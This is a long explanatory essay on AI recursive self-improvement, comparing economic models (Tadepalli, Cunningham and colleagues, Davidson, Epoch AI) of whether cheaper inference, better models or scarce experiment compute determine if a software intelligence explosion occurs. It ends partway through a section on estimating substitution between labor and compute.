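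More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers that make the researchers cheaper to run. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

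But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing half again as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long. An infinite number of doublings would then take eight months in total, which is impossible, so the toy model must be missing a physical limit. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling that needs exactly twice as much research as the last.

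Researchers express the same condition as a single number, r, the returns to research. For efficiency, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. The pace of the loop follows from r in a few steps, provided that agents do all the research and that twice as many agents produce twice as much of it:

- One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of the total research done so far, so that total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
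- Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
- Twice as many agents are available to do it.

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table applies this formula to a case in which the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
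|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings of efficiency make AI labor about a thousand times cheaper. At r = 1.07 this takes only 11 months less than at r = 1. The doubling time falls by half only after about 15 doublings, when efficiency has risen some 40,000-fold. A value of r slightly above one meets the formal condition for an explosion, but for years growth would look much like a steady exponential.

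Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software therefore improves about thirtyfold within a year, before progress becomes slow.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden extended this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organization that also published Eth and Davidson's paper. The extended model accounts for the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel and for the part of progress that depends on experiments. The ratio of doubling times becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where doubling the amount of parallel labor multiplies the pace of research by 2^p. Their median for p is 0.3. At that value, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long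 as the one before when r is 2, compared with 0.71 in the original model, and 1.05 times as long when r is 0.8, compared with 1.19. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but more gradually in both cases.

Forethought's model also includes a ceiling on how good software can become, and r falls linearly to zero as software approaches it. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, an initial r of 1.07 would drop below one after roughly a fivefold gain. The loop would start to slow before anyone could easily tell it had been accelerating.

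### Why one speedup does not compound

A single optimization can double the number of agents and so double the pace of research, as long as the agents have useful work to do. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on what the agents find and whether the developer uses those findings to run even more of them.

Suppose a developer's agents would need twelve months for the next doubling of efficiency, but a new serving method doubles the number of agents and cuts the time to six months. The developer then passes all further savings on to its customers, so the number of research agents stays the same. At r = 1.07, each doubling takes 1.91 times as much research as the last, so the next two take 11.5 and 22 months. Every later result arrives sooner because of the new method, but by the second doubling the pace is almost back to where it started. If the developer instead uses each gain to run more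 agents, the same three doublings take 6, 5.7 and 5.5 months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which came out in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox engineers who were designing the next copier. In principle this was a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once, since a better copier hardly made it easier to invent another one.

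Cloudflare's threefold speedup of Kimi K2.5 is likewise a one-time gain for anyone who runs that model. A compounding loop needs a long series of such gains, and developers can repeat some methods more often than others. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights halves their size twice, and only two more halvings are possible before each weight is a single bit. The population argument therefore depends on researchers continually finding new kinds of savings, and r measures whether they find them fast enough.

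### Adding the tasks that AI cannot do

The formula for doubling times assumes that agents already do all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines what happens while humans still do part of it. Karthik Tadepalli works at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, and published the paper in October 2026. It begins with an equation that economists have used since the 1990s to describe how research produces technological progress:

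rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles progress, and if it is lower, some of the added effort is wasted because researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × R^λ ÷ A^β. As technology advances, the denominator rises, so the growth rate can hold steady only if research effort keeps growing. In an ordinary economy, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for long, so population growth sets the long-run pace of technological growth. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows through efficiency gains, which Tadepalli calls "population growth for AI labor".

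The usual form of the equation treats research as one homogeneous quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

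Tadepalli avoids this by dividing research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is AI's output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Humans and AI are interchangeable within a task that AI can do, but extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another, because research needs all of them. Both capability and efficiency rise as technology advances.

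The following table gives total research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone. The figures come from Tadepalli's formula, using the paper's central value for how well tasks can replace one another. "10 times" means AI labor equal to ten times that of the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor equal to the human staff | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
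| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | about 370 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | about 130,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, cheaper inference soon stops helping much. Going from 100 agents per human to an unlimited number adds just 8% to total output, because the humans cannot keep up on the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some parts of a process become very cheap, the remaining parts determine its pace.

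Greater capability alone also raises research output only up to a limit. If the supply of AI labor is fixed and only equals the human staff, it makes no difference whether AI can do 50% or 99% of the tasks, because the same labor is spread over more tasks and total output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labor. Output keeps growing only if AI becomes able to do more tasks and the number of agents also rises.

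This leads to Tadepalli's two conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β, which must exceed 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β), which must exceed 1

When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well tasks can replace one another, and is zero if they cannot do so at all. The efficiency returns are the r in the doubling-time formula. The capability returns are the number of times the maximum output, in the last column of the table, doubles for each doubling of total research. In the long run the smaller of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates, so very fast progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or vice versa.

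### The calibration

No one can observe λ, η or β directly, but Tadepalli shows that their individual values aren't needed. If technology and research input both grew at steady rates over some period, the efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) and research input growth at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Log points measure continuous growth, and 0.69 of them make one doubling. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research input, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. By the doubling-time formula, each doubling of efficiency would take 2.3 times as long as the last at the low end of that interval and about two thirds as long at the high end.

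Research input here means the number of employees at frontier AI companies since late 2022. It grew far faster than the 5% a year for research as a whole, since these companies can hire from a much larger pool. Their staff has more than doubled every year, which cannot continue indefinitely. The calibration is in effect a test of whether AI labor could take over from hiring, and it shows that efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the staff who produced the gains.

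Capability seems to have more room to grow. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Together with the central value for substitution between tasks, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

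This number is based on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of METR's measured tasks take a human more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5, while research projects can last for months. When Tadepalli fits the distribution to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, the capability returns drop to about 1.4. They would also drop to about 1.3 if one task could not replace another at all. Both figures are still above one, but the two changes together would lower the returns to about 0.5.

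To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, so in this model efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

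The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an explosion, and other reasonable choices would change it. The efficiency rate, for example, is a weighted average of four estimates between 0.09 and 1.17 log points a year. The estimate based on inference prices gets half the weight, and the others get a sixth each. Weighting all four equally would lower the average to 0.79 and bring the efficiency returns down to 0.92, which is below the threshold. The 49% is also calculated as if the model included everything that matters, and Tadepalli says it does not.

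### How other estimates compare

Most earlier estimates of r are also close to one or somewhat above it. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. From these figures and a few adjustments, they estimate that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software in general. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because some of the past progress may have come from researchers being able to run more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the loop is about as likely to accelerate as not.

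These estimates include gains from smarter models as well as cheaper inference. Eth and Davidson count any improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. To reach its median of 1.2, Forethought starts with the 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it, because more efficient training can also produce smarter models. It then raises the figure for improvements made after the main training run, and lowers it for the lack of additional experiments, the fixed scale of hardware and returns that worsen over time. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6. This is a rough calculation, not Forethought's own estimate for inference efficiency, but it suggests that most of Forethought's case for acceleration comes from smarter models rather than more copies.

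Forethought's best-known result is a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year after AI takes over AI research. This result does not depend on progress accelerating further after the takeover. The model assumes that the takeover immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so a year at eight times the pace would produce four years' worth of overall progress. That is more than three years even if r is exactly one and the pace stays constant. Compounding matters more for the extreme outcome of ten years of progress in one, to which Forethought gives a probability of about 20%.

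### Weak points of the argument

Tadepalli's most serious omission is the compute for experiments. In the model, chips only run AI researchers, so a thousand times as many agents can produce a thousand times as much research on tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli describes the result as a theory of what AI labor can contribute, not a full account of compute. AI 2027's forecast gives the limit more weight. It keeps research agents at 6% of the leading company's compute throughout 2027, on the grounds that more agents would leave too little for experiments, whose share is projected to reach 35%.

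In an appendix, Tadepalli estimates the effect of counting experimental compute as a research input alongside staff. Research input then grew by about 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. This lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of the range, because the model is about inference compute.

The definition of efficiency is another problem. Tadepalli counts better work on a task as an efficiency gain, which assumes that doing a task extremely well is worth as much as doing it adequately at a lower cost. This may be close enough for writing a routine test program. But even within a single task, such as choosing a research direction, the problem of the students and Radford can recur, because a hundred mediocre choices may be worth less than one very good one. An AI that chose directions better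 than any human would count only as a more efficient one, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

The broad definition also means that the 1.07 covers more than the methods that make serving cheaper. The inference compute needed for a given benchmark score falls when developers improve a chip's serving software, but also when they train a small model to do what only a large one could do before. Batching and paging only let more copies of the same model run. No one has published a value of r for such serving improvements alone, and that value could be well below 1.07 if better small models produced most of the measured gain.

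The data also come from different periods. Staff growth is measured mostly from late 2022 on, the fall in inference compute from April 2024 to November 2025, and two of the other three efficiency estimates cover 2012 to 2023. The ratio is meaningful only if the staff counted did the research behind the efficiency gains, but many of the gains in open models came from researchers outside the companies whose employees Tadepalli counts. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing the same efficiency growth by that rate would put the returns above 4. However, if AI tools already made each employee more productive, research input grew faster than headcount, and the true returns are lower than estimated.

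These corrections point in different directions, and some are much larger than the 7% by which the central estimate exceeds the threshold. The finding that the return to efficiency is lower than the return to capability is less fragile than the finding that it exceeds one, because both returns are divided by research growth, so an error in that figure shifts them together. The comparison still depends on the capability estimate, which uses 15 long tasks.

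### Slowing efficiency as a policy

Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the closer constraint and concludes that a government that wanted to prevent a software intelligence explosion could try to slow efficiency growth. In the model, keeping the efficiency returns at or below one would prevent the explosion however fast capability improves, and at the central estimate this would take a reduction of only about 6%. Slowing capability growth would not affect long-run acceleration until the capability returns fell below the efficiency returns, which at the central estimates would take a cut of more than two thirds.

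The 6% figure depends on the estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns, which is uncertain. If the returns were 2.52, the top of the interval, the government would have to cut them by 60%, and if they were 0.8, it would not have to cut them at all. The government would therefore need to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the leading companies, but published estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli considers measuring it better the most valuable next step. In the simulations, knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Eth and Davidson had already proposed that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outside parties.

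Even with good measurements, a government would find it hard to limit efficiency alone. Efficiency here includes better work on tasks that AI can already do, so a cap would have to cover many improvements to the models as well as faster serving. Developers also want those improvements for their customers, and much of the serving software is open to anyone.

The policy also would not limit the number of chips. The model holds that number fixed, but Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than Tadepalli's 2.5-fold growth in efficiency. A developer whose stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year could more than triple its agents annually without any gain in efficiency.

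## The case that the gains compound through better models

Faster serving lets a developer run more copies of a model but doesn't change the model. On a rival view, gains compound through more capable models. Agents discover a better way to train, the developer uses it to train a stronger model on the same chips, and the stronger model is better at discovering training methods. If so, a serving speedup matters mainly to the extent that it frees chips for training or makes part of the training faster.

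### The core loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this feedback with a small economic model. Recursive self-improvement is a common name for AI systems improving AI systems, and people define it in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues ask something narrower: could AI progress keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs? Their core loop has three steps:

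1. Researchers and AI systems raise algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a developer needs only half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability.
2. With the same training compute, higher algorithmic efficiency produces a more capable model.
3. The more capable model helps find further improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

As an example of the first step, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between that model's release in 2019 and 2026. Batching or paging the cache would not count toward this factor, because they lower the cost of running a finished model, not of training it.

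Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 0.6. They then add the strength of a shorter loop, in which past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If that strength is 0.2, the total is 0.8. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds one, so in this example algorithms would keep improving, but at a falling growth rate.

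To estimate the total from data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r in the population argument, but measures how fast training, rather than inference, gets cheaper.

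### The calibration

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, as have frontier developers' staff and the compute available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate that the return to research is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Among past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with a score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

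With these values, acceleration requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. Over 4.5 points, gains of that size roughly double research effort. At a return of 1, that is just enough to keep algorithmic efficiency doubling at a constant pace.

The actual gain per point has probably been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't currently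 sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the table repeats the paper's calculation for each, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (early training only, at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
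| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, so the paper's negative answer depends on the lower estimates of algorithmic progress.

The 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, and engineering labor is only one input to research. Some of the gain also came from using more agents, not better ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces a new family of models, reports that the company's internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold in six months. All of this suggests that the gain from better models alone is below 9%.

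But 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the gains may have come late. If the fourfold increase had come with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have met the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

A fixed stock of chips creates another difficulty for this loop. The paper cites evidence that algorithms for the early stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at large scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. Some discoveries may therefore help only in training runs too large for the developer's chips. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until the developer got more training compute. But the faster improvement at large scale may have come about because companies kept making their runs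 larger, which led researchers to find algorithms suited to them. With a fixed stock, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do.

### What a better model is worth in copies

Epoch AI gives a separate reason for investing in the model. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so each copy benefits from everything spent on training. No employer could spend that much educating one person.

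Epoch turns this into a formula with two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output. A developer can also get the same output from less inference compute by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for longer than usual or by teaching it to imitate a larger one. Together, the two assumptions give:

output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c

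Epoch's earlier work on this trade-off suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both its training and inference compute gets four times the output.

With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency gains take the place of extra compute. A serving improvement that doubles throughput doubles output. An improvement that halves the compute needed for training multiplies output by 2^c, which is also a doubling if c is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a related estimate, derived from Epoch's work, that a one-point gain on the capabilities index is equivalent to having about 15 to 30% more agents. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which is equivalent to having between two and almost four times as many agents. On these figures, a training gain raises output at least as much as an equal serving gain, but perhaps no more.

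The formula also helps a developer decide how to use freed chips. Suppose that c is 1 and serving becomes twice as fast. If the agents keep all their chips, output doubles. If the developer instead keeps the number of agents constant and moves half of the agents' chips to training, output more than doubles only if training compute does, which requires the agents to have had more than twice as many chips as training. A developer with few chips assigned to agents should therefore run more copies first.

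Epoch expects the trade-off to work over only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, no number of copies of a weak model can match a strong one, and a better model is worth more than the formula implies. This is the strongest argument for the model-centered view, although there is the least data beyond that range.

A developer can also use a training improvement to train a smaller model that matches the old one and makes agents cheaper to run. In OpenAI's announcement, for example, GPT‑5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI estimated that Luna cost less than half as much to run.

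One rough estimate from an online forum divides such gains into more copies, faster copies and better copies. It assumes that cutting the cost of running a given model is somewhat easier than making frontier training more efficient, so the work that would double algorithmic efficiency could instead make inference 2.38 times cheaper. The same chips would run 2.38 times as many copies. Each copy would also be about 1.33 times as fast, because a smaller model has fewer layers to compute one after another.

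To allow for duplicated effort, the estimate raises the number of copies to the power 0.7, which gives 1.83, and the speed to the power 0.3, which gives 1.09. The product is 2, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labor. Nearly all of the increase comes from the number of copies, and better work per token contributes nothing in the basic calculation. Allowing for some effort on speed and quality raises the result to about 2.1.

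The 2.38 is a guess. The estimate puts the exponent behind it anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and over that range doubling algorithmic efficiency would multiply research labor by 1.3 to 3. The even exchange is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the method shows that a discovery about training can increase the number of agents without producing a stronger model.

### Generation inside reinforcement learning

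Serving improvements also speed up training directly. Early in training, a model learns to predict existing text and writes nothing itself. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights after each round to make successful behavior more likely.

Producing these attempts is inference, so a faster kernel or a better scheduler shortens this part of training, while the adjustment of the weights takes as long as before. If generation takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, then:

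training speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

The table applies the formula to three assumed values of s. The share is higher when attempts are long, as they are when the model learns to work as an agent.

| Share of time spent on generation | Generation twice as fast | Three times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 1.88 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.5 | 10 |

*Prorsa* measured idle time of 36 to 60% during generation. If better scheduling removed all of it, generation would become 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast. If generation takes up 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning, the whole process would speed up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

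The gain for all of training is smaller because the early stage does not benefit. If reinforcement learning took half of the total training time and generation took 70% of that half, doubling generation speed would make training as a whole 1.21 times as fast.

Repeated gains of this kind also shrink over time, because the steps that haven't been sped up take up most of the remaining time. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing inference.

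Within those limits, the two accounts of the loop overlap. If an agent finds a faster way to generate text, the developer can run more agents and use reinforcement learning to train a stronger model in the same chip time. Trial runs of new reinforcement learning methods also take less chip time, so the developer can test more methods on the same chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues count such a speedup as algorithmic efficiency only if it reduces training compute, not just the time that chips stand idle.

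### The labor side's reply

Those who think the growing number of agents matters most can reply that a better AI model still needs chips to run on. If the number of agents is fixed, an AI model that can do more kinds of work leaves less labor for each kind. This is why Tadepalli's model requires sufficient returns in both efficiency and capability.

This reply assumes that the new model uses as much chip time per task as the old one. If the new model needs fewer tokens, or can replace several weaker agents, the effective population grows even with the same number of copies. If it is larger and uses more chip time per task, the population shrinks.

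Cunningham and colleagues accept that a shortage of inference compute could hold back the core loop. In an appendix, they add a separate loop for inference efficiency. Better models find ways to run AI with less compute, so the same chips provide more AI labor, which helps improve training. The strengths of the two loops add up, so the inference loop could push the total above one even if the core loop alone fell short.

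At 9% per point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the inference loop would have to supply the other 0.4. If every doubling of training efficiency eventually led to one doubling of inference efficiency, each doubling of AI labor would have to raise training efficiency by at least 0.4 doublings, or about a third.

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the inference loop is currently this strong. METR let agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' progress curve comes from one run on one task that people had already optimized heavily, so it is weak evidence about newer areas of research.

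### Where the chips go

The size of each loop also depends on how developers divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, which the company split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic had about 1.19 million. The five developers with the most computing power, these two and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX, had about 6.1 million in total.

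Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operational supply at that time at around 16 million, assuming that chips start work three months after their sale. The five developers had about 38% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15 to 20%, and their computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If that difference lasted, they would use around 80% of the world's supply within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's, and more of their progress would come from gains in software.

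Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training whose results weren't released directly. If the same split held at the end of 2025, final training runs used about 5% of all OpenAI's chips, or 87,000 H100 equivalents.

Final training runs use so few of OpenAI's chips that a serving speedup could greatly increase the compute available for them. If inference became twice as efficient and demand stayed the same, about a quarter of OpenAI's chips would be free. Moving them all to final training runs would increase training compute sixfold. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, the resulting model would score almost 12 points higher, roughly three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. OpenAI could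 do this only once, and a run six times as large would probably need more experiments to prepare.

However, OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity. Stewart reports that Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found the same worldwide, with demand for tokens apparently growing much faster than supply. By the time of Epoch's May 2026 estimates, an hour on a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three times when attempts to save computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse.

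Under such conditions, customers can use most of the computing capacity that a serving speedup frees. A developer may prefer this, because the revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a further feedback loop, but it falls outside the case where the stock of chips is fixed.

Chips within the research organization also move easily between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the chips this freed. Chips freed by a serving improvement would probably be put to use just as quickly, and they might well go to more training rather than more agents.

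Research agents seem to use a small but fast-growing share of total compute. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran roughly 30,000 agents at a time in September 2026. Even if each had used a whole H100 equivalent, they would have needed only 2.5% of the chips Epoch estimates Anthropic had nine months earlier.

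The share of research spending that goes to inference is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not publish the share itself. That share must have been 1% or less at the start of the six months, since no share can exceed 100%.

OpenAI's figures on individual use allow a rough estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to researchers' inference. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average might then be around $4,000 a day, or $4 million for every 1,000 researchers. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If half of that goes to research, every 1,000 researchers would use about 6% of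 research compute, and less if customer prices are well above OpenAI's own costs.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate the gain per capability point from this share. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its marginal contribution to research effort, so at a 10% share, 1% more AI labor raises research effort by 0.1%. One capability point is equivalent to 15 to 30% more agents, which would then raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, inference would have to take at least half of all research spending.

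By the same calculation, the 9% from the engineers' survey would imply a share of roughly 30 to 60%, far above what OpenAI's figures suggest. The engineers may have overestimated how much Claude helps them. Or developers may still spend much less on research agents than would pay off, in which case their current budgets understate what a better model adds to research.

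## The case that experiments are scarcer than workers

Researchers usually have to run a new training method on chips to find out whether it works. More agents can propose more methods and write the code faster, but they do not add chips for test runs. Once the agents have reduced the computing each experiment needs as far as they can, the number of chips limits the pace of research. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would eventually slow. Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

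AI agents worsen the shortage of experiments in one respect, because each additional agent needs chip time that could have gone to an experiment. A newly hired human researcher thinks without using any of the developer's chips. Cheaper inference reduces the chip time each agent needs, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments.

### How far extra labor can go

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, states the objection with a formula that economists use for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

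pace of progress = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × experimental compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 today, so the pace is also 1. Davidson gives each input a weight of one half because developers currently seem eager for more of both. ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) at every level of the inputs, so economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and no amount of labor can push the pace above a ceiling while experimental compute stays fixed.

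Davidson's main illustration uses ρ = −0.2. With ten times the labor, the labor term is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The compute term stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace of 2.8. With 100 times the labor, the pace is 6. As labor grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
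|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The table assumes that the number of chips used for experiments stays fixed. If a developer instead starts with a shared stock split equally between agents and experiments, then moves half of the experiment chips to agents, it has 1.5 times as many agents and half as many experiments. At ρ = −0.2, the pace falls by 16%.

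A serving speedup that doubles the agents per chip raises the pace of research by 40%, because it takes no chips from experiments. The developer should then move a few of the agents' chips to experiments, although this gains almost nothing at first. If each chip could run 1,000 times as many agents, experiments should get about three quarters of the chips, and the pace would be 12.3, compared with 10.4 without reallocation. Reallocation can at most double the ceiling, to 64, because experiments cannot use more than the whole stock of chips. So if labor and experiments are complements, a developer that keeps finding serving improvements should use some of the chips they free to run more experiments.

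Scarce experiments can stop the loop even at ρ = 0, where no ceiling exists. If agents and experiments have equal weights, doubling the number of agents raises research effort only 1.41-fold, and r, the returns to research, has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. If experiments have a weight of two thirds, r has to exceed 3. Among the published estimates of r that Tadepalli lists, the highest central value given as a single number is 1.89, for language models. Only the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would be enough.

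### Estimating substitution from what developers bought

The values of ρ in this debate first came from other industries. Epoch AI researchers used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.4 and the ceiling near 6. According to Davidson, economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100.

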